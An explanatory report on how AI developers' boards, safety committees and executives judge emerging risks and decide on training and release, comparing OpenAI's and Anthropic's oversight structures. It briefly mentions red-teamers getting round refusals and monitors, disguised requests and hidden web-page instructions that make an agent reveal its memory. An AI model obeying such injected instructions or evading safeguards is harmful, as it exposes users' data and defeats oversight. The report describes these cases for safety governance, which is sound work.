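# How boards and safety committees at AI developers judge emerging risks

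## What boards and safety committees decide, and on what evidence

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. The European Union has a voluntary Code of Practice for such companies, and the experts who drafted its provisions on severe risk assumed that they would cover only about 5 to 15 firms (the text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). From time to time, each firm has to decide whether a model is safe enough to keep training, use or sell. A small group of executives, staff committee members and directors makes that decision.

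Most of these companies publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, has a lower threshold and includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the *Preparedness Framework*, but it remains a useful guide to the steps between a test result and a decision.

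### Advising, deciding and overseeing

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive and answers for the company's conduct, but it does not manage the daily work. The board can give a task, such as overseeing safety, to a committee made up of a few of its members. An internal safety committee ranks below the board. Its members are employees or executives who review the evidence on a model and either advise on the decision or make it.

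A body's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a board of directors or an internal safety committee. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has a "Frontier AI Governance Board". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its membership: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. All four work for the company, so this board is an internal safety committee.

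An adviser weighs the evidence and recommends a course of action, which the decision-maker may reject. The decision-maker also accepts the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. An overseer checks that the others do their jobs properly, and may have the power to demand information or reverse a decision. At OpenAI, for example, an advisory group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

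Directors usually learn about a model from the executives they oversee, which is the weak point of the arrangement. The Code of Practice addresses this by separating the roles further. Executives in charge of research or products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, who must not run those activities, supports and monitors them, and someone else gives the directors assurance that the process is adequate. In many industries, internal audit does that last job, as a team that reports directly to the board rather than senior management. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) recommends such a team for AI companies, partly because it could give directors a more accurate picture of the current risk level.

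### Four decisions

The earliest decision is whether to start or continue training. A model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it, because a thief might copy it, an employee might misuse it, or it might act in ways its developers did not intend. For models at the highest level of capability, OpenAI requires safeguards during development and commits to halting further development until it has specified them. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before release, and 94% that they should also do so before training.

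Anthropic made a decision of this kind in late 2026. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had disclosed it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in which he wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as intended) and the security around it. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the delay.

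The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company. Employees may give the model practical work and access to company systems long before customers see it, so reviewing models only before release misses this period. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

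Release is the decision the public sees, and a company has options between releasing a model fully and withholding it. It can admit only vetted customers at first, widen access as it learns how people use the model, or limit what the model will do.

The last decision is whether to pause work on a model or withdraw it. Companies that follow the Code restrict, withdraw or recall a model when its risks are no longer acceptable. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it had paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it cannot recall the copies.

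### Kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence comes from past events involving models already in use. Incident reports describe a harm or failure, the chain of events behind it and the probable cause. Under the Code, companies send a first report to the EU's AI Office within two days if their model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within ten for a death. Companies also look for patterns in near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Monitoring is more routine. Automated filters and human reviewers examine what people ask a released model to do and how it responds.

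Capability evaluations test what a model can do in a dangerous field, such as cyberattack or biology. OpenAI's biological tests, for example, cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. Testers may use a version that does not refuse dangerous requests and give it the best available software tools. Red-teaming tests the safeguards as well, by having specialists play the attacker and try to get forbidden help. Both methods examine the model as it is today, so committees have to infer from the results what strangers might do with it later.

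OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because outsiders may find better methods. It also uses low scores to help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. These positions are in tension, because a low score rules out danger only to the extent that the testers tried as hard as a determined attacker would, and somebody has to judge whether they did.

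Outside assessors may run their own tests, attack the safeguards or give a second opinion on the company's evidence. They can investigate a past failure or test a new model. Their work is valuable because they need not share the company's assumptions or its interest in an early release, though the company often chooses the assessors and controls their access.

Only forecasts are directly about the future, and at the time of the decision, nobody can yet check whether they are right. Companies that follow the Code estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest level of risk they have reached so far. Koessler and Schuett also recommend two older methods. In scenario analysis, people work forward from the present through possible developments and look for the dangers in each. The Delphi technique collects and combines experts' forecasts.

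### Known and emerging risks

Koessler and Schuett give one standard definition of risk as a combination of a harm's probability and its severity. For a known risk, a company can estimate the probability from past events. Suppose customers send a model ten million requests a month, and reviewers find that 200 of those requests, or one in 50,000, obtained help the company forbids. If neither the model nor its users change much, the company can expect a similar rate next month and can check whether a new filter lowers it.

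Nobody can estimate from past events how often an emerging risk will cause harm, because the capability or use that would cause it is new. If a model gained the ability last week to help novices build biological weapons, the fact that no novice has built one with its help is very weak evidence that the risk is low, because novices have had almost no opportunity to try.

OpenAI notes in a footnote to the *Preparedness Framework* that past deployments are a good source of information about existing risks, but new ones may call for significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". The company's two capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards, roughly follow this distinction. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability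 as one that could open unprecedented pathways.

The match is only rough. Even at the "High" level, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm was out of reach with the tools of about 2021. Terrorists have used chemical weapons before, but that record cannot show how often such attacks would occur once capable models had removed the need for expertise. A familiar risk can therefore still be an emerging one, because its frequency under the new conditions is unknown. Where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, the Code invokes the precautionary principle and calls on companies to project current trends in development and adoption when they identify risks.

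### From a test result to a decision

The following example, including its figures, is invented to show where people have to use judgement. A company has a new model, Larch, and follows roughly the steps in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Under the company's capability threshold for cyberattack, a model reaches the threshold if it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets without human help. Testing this directly would require attacking a real target, so the staff build a substitute test of 100 exercises on simulated networks. They agree in advance that a score of 60 will indicate that a model may have reached the threshold. The test already depends on judgement, because people chose which attacks to simulate and what score to use.

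Larch solves 52 of the exercises. After an engineer spends a week improving its software tools, it solves 58. The internal safety committee can now find that Larch has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The score is still two short of the threshold, but one engineer gained six points in a week, so someone outside the company seems very likely to gain two more eventually. The committee therefore asks for research. Outside specialists work with Larch for two weeks and report that it usually fails at one step of an attack, but they disagree about whether a competent criminal could do that step by hand. The committee cannot rule out that Larch has crossed the threshold, so it treats Larch as if it had. OpenAI says it has done the same with real models, even without direct evidence that they had reached the level in question.

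Attention then turns to safeguards. The company trains Larch to refuse requests for attacks and adds an automated monitor. Red-teamers make 200 attempts to get round both, and three succeed, a rate of 1.5%. Whether that is good depends on the attacker. If each attempt had the same chance and none affected the others, someone who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78.

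The company might ban such a person after the tenth attempt, and one success might not do serious damage. Real criminals might also be less skilled than the red team, or more patient. The committee has evidence on some of these points and relies on opinion for the rest. It describes the residual risk as "low" without giving a number, and recommends releasing Larch only to vetted security firms.

The chief executive has the final say and accepts the recommendation. Like the committee, she takes into account that a competitor released a similar model last month, since a danger that already exists elsewhere changes how much Larch would add. A week later, the board committee reads a summary. It asks why a score of 58 counted as crossing the threshold and whether she had heard about the specialists' disagreement before she decided, then lets the decision stand.

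Nobody in this sequence was careless, but they had no count of real attacks made with Larch or anything like it. They relied on tests that used simulated networks in place of real ones and hired experts in place of criminals. Better tests would resemble real attacks more closely, but somebody would still have to judge how large the remaining difference was.

There are three broad views of how a company should make that judgement, and they differ mainly over what should count as enough evidence when the harm has never occurred. The first is that the company should rely on tests and experience, release models in stages and correct its mistakes while they are small. The second is that the company must show that a model is safe before it proceeds. Supporters of the third view worry more about who is judging, and want independent checks on the company's evidence under either standard.

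## Who decides at the main companies

Under the published rules of both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's chief executive can delegate that decision, and Anthropic's shares it with one other executive. The companies differ more in what directors can do when they disagree with the chief executive.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

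OpenAI's internal safety committee is the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from several parts of the company. OpenAI describes its work in Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework. The group reviews the reports on each model the framework covers, judges how capable the model is and how much risk remains after safeguards, and sends a recommendation with its reasons to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a person he designates. Altman or his delegate makes the final decision, accepts any residual risk, and decides what resources go into the safeguards.

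The advisers depend on the leadership they advise, which appoints them for one-year terms, may reappoint them, and chooses the chair, who has the last word within the group. Leadership can also decide without consulting the group, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". Members who object to a release can record their objection but can't delay the release. OpenAI undertakes to document the group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for sensitive information, so they could find out if Altman had overruled his advisers.

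The group has more control over what gets examined. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it decides whether a model falls under the framework when this is unclear. If its members failed to recognise a new danger at that stage, the company would probably not design a test for it, and Altman would see no reason to hesitate in the later reports.

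As with releases, the group recommends changes to the framework and leadership decides whether to make them. The person the thresholds constrain can therefore approve changes to them.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the first members, with fellow directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, so he helped to oversee his own decisions. In September 2024, OpenAI made the committee independent of management. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency. OpenAI said at the time that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

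The committee's legal position changed in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and placed it under the control of a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside investors' returns. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the Foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors.

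OpenAI also signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, who had reviewed the change. The memorandum lets the committee require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This is especially important for emerging risks because OpenAI wrote its thresholds for dangers it had already thought of. A committee that could only enforce those thresholds would have no grounds to stop a model over a danger they left out.

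The memorandum gives the committee itself the power to stop releases. Appendix B, which OpenAI wrote six months earlier, gives the committee a weaker role. Committee members have "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports, but only the full board can reverse a decision.

Appendix B does not require the committee to approve a release. A model goes out unless the directors intervene, and to do so in time they must learn of a doubtful decision before the release, most likely from the executives who made it. If the committee's approval were required, executives would have to persuade the directors before releasing a model.

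It is also unclear how regularly the earlier steps happen. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI wrote that safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. But under Appendix B, the group reviews every deployment within the framework's scope. The later post might use looser wording only because it also covers research and internal use.

The committee's independence depends partly on who else sits on the two boards. Taylor chairs both the Foundation and the business, and many other directors serve on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worried that directors who serve on both would find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board.

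Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026. He also attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. According to the Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. Someone with that background can question how the staff ran a test, where another director might have to rely on the summary. He has kept his government post as a senior technical adviser but will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI, so the government loses some of his expertise.

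The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU, also oversee severe risks for the purposes of EU law. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to presenting material changes in the framework to both these directors and the Safety and Security Committee.

### Whether the 2025 framework still applies

These rules come from the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement as of mid-November 2026. When it introduced the Frontier Governance Framework in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document refers readers to Appendix B for how the company governs releases. Constantin reported the planned rewrite in August, but on 19 November Stokel-Walker still described the same path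 from the advisory group to Altman.

OpenAI's delay in updating its framework left a gap in its rules. In April 2025, OpenAI had no models at the "Critical" level, its higher capability threshold, and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra had reached that level for cyberattack, and linked to the 2025 version of the framework. That version gives examples of adequate safeguards for a "High" capability, but for a "Critical" one it contains only a commitment to halt development until OpenAI has set a standard.

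In the Astra announcement, OpenAI described the safeguards it considered necessary. They may well have been adequate, but a company that sets a standard while a model is waiting for release will find it easier to fit the standard to that model. An overseer with the power to stop a release regardless of the thresholds is most useful in this situation.

### Anthropic's executives and board

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the company's assessment of a risk is adequate and on the plans for development or release that follow from it. The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were co-founders of the company, as Amodei is.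 A co-founder may have the standing to contradict the chief executive, but also shares much of the chief executive's history and interests.

The two executives need permission when Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because its models add little to the dangers that other developers' models already pose. If its Risk Report, the company's written assessment of those dangers, relies heavily on that argument, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body described below, must explicitly approve it. The chief executive in the Larch example made a version of this argument when she took a competitor's release into account. The argument can be sound, but every company in a race can make it by citing the others.

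OpenAI can make a similar adjustment to its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. Among other conditions, it must acknowledge the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the competitor, but its directors do not have to vote on the change.

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market flotation on 26 October 2026 and amended it before becoming a public company on 19 November. Sharma's summary of the prospectus describes how the company decides on releases. Before each release, a group of specialists called the Frontier Red Team examines capabilities that could help cyberattackers. Anthropic then decides case by case, and may delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee the process. Its two members are not Anthropic executives. According to The Standard's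 *Who controls powerful AI?*, they are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

The prospectus does not make clear who has the last word on a release, as Stokel-Walker concluded. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the clearest answer, naming Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Directors can normally overrule executives, but the prospectus alone does not tell investors whether directors would expect to hear about a disputed release beforehand.

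### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep Anthropic to its public purpose. It should have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust holds a special class of shares that carry no right to profits but let the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors, a majority of the board.

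The trustees cannot directly dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and there is no sign that they can veto a particular release outside the Risk Report procedure. If they thought a model was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors to act, or replace some of them and wait for the new board to do so. This could work for a dispute about the company's general direction, but it would be a slow way to stop a model due out the following week.

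Even the Trust's majority on the board depends on it filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed the directors on 7 October 2026, under the rules in force before the flotation. The Trust had elected Narasimhan, Liddell and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and its fourth seat was vacant. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom a class of investors had elected.

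The vacant board seat removed the majority that the structure was supposed to guarantee to directors elected by the Trust. Suppose Amodei had approved a release while the seat was vacant. If the Trust's three directors had opposed it and the other three had supported it, the vote would have been tied. The rules allowed the chief executive to break a tie, so Amodei could have settled the challenge to his own decision. With a fourth director, the Trust's group would have won by four votes to three.

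Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that Anthropic's founders had helped to select the first ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Both points affect how the Trust would handle an emerging risk. Even an entirely independent trustee may have to rely on Anthropic's staff to explain what a test result means.

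### The founders' votes

Seven co-founders, including the two Amodeis, control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a jointly owned company, including votes to elect the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the joint holding, so any four of the original seven can direct it (see also Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

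Shareholders don't vote on whether to release a model, so the founders' 50.1% affects safety decisions only indirectly. It protects the executives both from investors who want faster releases and from investors who want more caution, and the founders decide which group to listen to. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as also letting the founders overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees join them. If he is right, the Trust would be a strong check on an isolated chief executive but a weak one on a chief executive whose co-founders and staff agreed with him.

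Outside shareholders would find it hard to enforce the Trust's terms in court. Sharma explains that to sue, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of a defined pool of voting shares for a year, and must keep that much until the case ends. The pool excludes the shares of the founders' company and the trustees. At the $1.5 trillion valuation mentioned in The Standard's report, such a holding would probably be worth $100 billion or more. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company have their own rights to enforce the terms.

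OpenAI's overseers have more direct power over releases than Anthropic's. Kolter's committee can halt a particular model, while Anthropic's trustees mostly have power over who sits on the board. Anthropic's arrangement might still lead to more caution if the Trust chose directors willing to challenge Amodei early. At both companies, directors may also struggle to use their formal power against a popular chief executive, as OpenAI's board did in 2023 when it dismissed Altman and he returned four days later.

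Money also affects whether anyone with the power to stop would use it. Sharma suggests that before a board approves a launch, it should ask the finance chief how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers and staff pay. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion in hand and had committed roughly $800 billion to buying computing power. It could afford to wait several weeks for better evidence, but a long pause would be much harder because many bills would continue without revenue from the new model.

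### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

The other large developers mostly assign the decision to executives or internal councils. The arrangements below come from frameworks they published in 2025 and may have changed since.

Google DeepMind gives a council more than an advisory role. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability can go on general release only after the "appropriate" governance body accepts its safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for its stated use. The framework lists several bodies that might review the company's response to such a model, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and a compliance council at Google, but it leaves unclear which one would decide in a given case. These councils are internal, so the decision still rests with the company's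 management.

At Microsoft, staff prepare an assessment and a recommendation for the executive officers in charge of AI governance, who make the final decision or delegate it. Microsoft's framework also places the process under internal audit and board oversight, which the company uses for many kinds of risk. The framework does not describe a board committee specifically for judging AI models.

Amazon requires the team that tests a model to report any result above a capability threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of the model's developers, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and decides whether to go ahead. The security officer and the lawyers can offer a different view, but the senior vice-president is judging work he or she is responsible for. The EU's Code of Practice separates the roles to avoid this conflict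 of interest.

Under Meta's February 2025 framework, researchers, product staff and, where needed, reviewers from other fields examine the risk that remains after safeguards. A leadership team then decides whether to approve the model, ask for more tests or require better safeguards. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, planned in its August 2025 framework to name a "risk owner" for each of several dangers, such as cyberattack and loss of control. The risk owner would be responsible for reducing that danger, but could do little about a hasty release without the authority to delay it.

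The table sets out the roles at each company. A dash marks a role for which there is no clearly identified person or body.

| Company | Adviser | Decider | Overseer | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Safety and Security Committee | The decider, the committee and the full board |
| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team, through its tests | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, with its safety and risk committee; Long-Term Benefit Trust | The deciders and the board; the Trust can refuse to approve some Risk Reports and otherwise acts by changing directors |
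| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | The "appropriate" governance body | AGI Safety Council, which reviews how the framework works | The body that judges the safety case |
| Microsoft | Staff who prepare the assessment | Executive officers for AI governance or delegates | Board and internal audit | The executive officers |
| Amazon | Testing team | Senior leadership | — | Senior leadership |
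| Meta | Research and product staff, with other reviewers | Leadership team | — | Leadership team |
| xAI | Risk owners | — | — | — |

In most rows, the people who can stop a release are the same people who approve it. A dash under "Overseer" means that the framework gives no director the specific job of overseeing these decisions. The board could still intervene, since boards have general authority over executives at all these companies.

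### How the frameworks score on oversight

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an outside study from December 2025, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Its oversight criteria included a board committee that oversees decisions about risk, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and another governing body outside the board, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

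Companies score higher on these criteria if they state publicly who is responsible, which makes it easier to hold that person to account later. The criteria can't measure how well anyone does the job, because the study graded only documents. Anthropic's framework would have earned the same marks for the Trust whether or not its fourth seat on the board was filled. A company could also lose marks for leaving an active committee out of its framework, or gain them for describing one that rarely met.

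An outsider judging directors' conduct would need to know how often they asked for more evidence, what they heard about disagreements among staff, and whether they had ever held back a model that the chief executive wanted to release. Companies seldom have to disclose any of this. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because the law requires companies to publish little about it.

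## The case for judging by tests and experience

On this view, a company should measure what a model can do, release it in stages and correct problems as they appear. OpenAI (2025) described its own approach in similar terms before the Paris AI summit in February 2025, writing that it had grounded its Preparedness Framework in "science-driven assessments, iterative deployment, and continuous refinement". Iterative deployment is OpenAI's term for releasing a model in stages.

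### Why supporters prefer evidence to speculation

People can always imagine another way for a capable model to cause a disaster. A committee that gave weight to every such story could never approve a release. If it gave weight only to some, it would need a way to choose, and might pick the most vivid. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included a category for "unknown unknowns", which the company dropped in 2025. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is harsh about much of the new version but welcomes this change because the old category "never made sense".

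People can dispute a test's specific results, fix its flaws and run it again, without having to wait for events as they would with a forecast. In July 2025, OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, on about four thousand factual questions. It answered 91.4% correctly, fewer than an earlier model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the report on tests and safeguards that accompanied the release, staff then examined the answers and found cases in which the agent's more thorough research had exposed apparent flaws in the marking scheme. In 2026, the model Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might already have seen the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently.

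Tests cover only what their designers thought of, so supporters also want experience of real use. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with its memory switched off because an attacker could use instructions hidden in a web page to make the agent reveal what it remembered. The company also limited the agent's network access, and said it might revisit both restrictions. Developers can also learn from what happens inside the company. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that a security incident in July had shown why it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated computer system) alone to contain highly capable models.

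Learning from mistakes is only acceptable if the early mistakes are small. According to the same critique of OpenAI's framework, small-scale misuse of a model in biology or cyberattacks will probably happen, and be noticed, before any large-scale misuse. The company could then withdraw the model. This is plausible for cyberattacks, which criminals attempt constantly at every scale. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, because the first successful attack might be a large one. Withdrawing a model also gives no protection once the company has published its weights.

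Supporters argue that a committee that starts with poor tests and improves them will make better decisions than one that starts with stories, so their case doesn't require the tests to be good already. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, OpenAI called the empirical understanding of catastrophic risk "nascent" and promised to keep updating its assessments.

### From automated tests to a recommendation

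OpenAI's procedure, which the Larch example roughly followed, starts with automated tests and ends with two written reports. OpenAI applies it to every frontier model it plans to release, and to agents that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only employees will use them. An existing model may need a new assessment if its conditions of use change, such as when OpenAI publishes its weights. A smaller model made from one that stayed below the "High" threshold ordinarily needs no extra safeguards, so past findings affect how closely staff examine new models.

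Staff run every model in scope through a set of automated tests, which they can repeat often enough to keep up with frequent releases. They choose an indicative threshold for each test in advance, like the score of 60 in the Larch example. Otherwise, people who want to release a model could look at its score and decide that the danger starts slightly higher.

OpenAI wants these tests to have high precision and high recall, which means few false alarms and few missed dangers. If the staff lower the indicative score for a given test, they will miss fewer dangerous models but flag more harmless ones. In choosing the score, they are therefore partly deciding which mistake they would rather make.

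The staff collect the results in a Capabilities Report, together with anything that should affect how the committee interprets them. For example, ChatGPT agent had web access, so it could look up the answer to a problem it couldn't solve and still score well. OpenAI also warned that its confidence intervals might be too narrow. It calculated them by resampling the model's attempts at the same problems, which accounts for variation between attempts but doesn't fully account for the choice of problems, so the true uncertainty on a small test could be considerably larger.

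After reading the report, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper research, which OpenAI calls a deep dive. A deep dive might involve expert red-teamers, outside assessors or work in a biology laboratory. The group can also settle the question without one if the automated scores stay below their indicative levels. OpenAI runs deep dives periodically to check whether the automated tests measure the right things, but a gap in the tests could go unnoticed between deep dives.

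Judging risks by tests depends on having experienced people to run them. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the staff prepare a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, matches each to safeguards, gives evidence of how well they work and estimates the risk that remains. It also notes any important limits of the information. For misuse, the company can argue that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will stop them in time, or that it gives access only to people it can trust.

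Some of the evidence for these claims is the record of earlier releases, including how often users got round a model's refusals and how quickly staff closed the gaps. According to the critique, this record may reveal little about what a skilled team could do with repeated attempts on a new model. That objection is strongest when a single success would be intolerable, but the usual success rate is much more informative when the danger comes from hundreds of small attacks.

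OpenAI has corrected one mistake in how it tests safeguards. It used to repeat its capability evaluations with a model's safeguards switched on and take a low score as a sign that the safeguards worked. But a model may refuse a direct request and still comply when a user disguises it. In 2025, OpenAI called the old approach "flawed" and began assessing each safeguard more thoroughly.

The Safety Advisory Group can then make one of three findings. It can be confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and recommend release, ask for more evidence about them, or find them inadequate and propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The critique objects that OpenAI never defines "sufficiently". This is a serious gap because two committees could agree on every number in the same report and still reach opposite findings. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its requests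 for further action "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which may discourage members from asking for a long investigation.

When OpenAI accepts the remaining risk, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. The Frontier Governance Framework added this practice to OpenAI's published rules. The practice suits a company that learns from experience, because a later reviewer can compare those conditions with what happened.

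### When a competitor has already released a dangerous model

The Safety Advisory Group also considers the danger that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI takes this reasoning further in its clause on marginal risk, the risk that its own model adds to the existing total. The clause lets the company relax its safeguards after a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

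OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has happened, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. It must also share information to show that its safeguards are still stronger. The critique supports the clause, partly because it could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, but expresses doubt that OpenAI would stay more protective as promised.

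Staying ahead of a careless competitor is a weak requirement by itself. Suppose OpenAI blocked 99% of dangerous requests and the competitor blocked 80%. OpenAI could fall to 85% and still be more protective than the competitor, although 15 times as many dangerous requests would get through its safeguards. The condition on overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but it depends on what leadership considers a meaningful increase.

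### What a laboratory trial can tell a committee

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices, meaning people with only a basic relevant technical background, meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make one with laboratory equipment and no human intervention. Under Anthropic's current thresholds, CB-1 likewise covers help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, while the higher threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons that could do far more damage.

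A written test can show that a model knows how to carry out a laboratory procedure, but a novice who follows its advice may still fail. Hong and colleagues examined this in a randomised trial of 153 novices, published in February 2026, in which one group had AI help and the other did not. Of the novices with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

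Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. One more success with AI help would have almost erased the difference. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates:

exp(ln 0.79 ± 1.96 × 0.65) ≈ 0.22 to 2.8.

The result is therefore compatible with AI help either cutting a novice's chance of success to about a fifth or nearly tripling it. A committee could reasonably conclude that these models did not enable most novices to do the work, but not that they made no difference.

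The wording of the threshold makes the result harder to use. According to the critique, OpenAI doesn't make clear whether "High" means that a model enables 0.01% of novices to create a weapon or all of them. A trial with 153 participants could detect a change that affected most of them, but would almost certainly miss one that affected one novice in ten thousand, which could still be enough for a disaster if the model had many users.

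The models in the trial dated from mid-2025, so they were also old by the time the results appeared. A committee judging a model in late 2026 would have to estimate how much better the newer model was at guiding a novice, and it could not do that from the trial alone. Companies could shorten the delay by preparing the laboratory and protocol before a model is ready, but they would still need weeks or months to observe people doing the work.

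### Treating a threshold as crossed

Committees often have to decide before studies of this kind are complete. In such cases, OpenAI has taken the same precaution as the committee in the Larch example and treated a threshold as crossed when it could not rule this out. It did so in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, the first product it classified as "High" for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for the "High" level.

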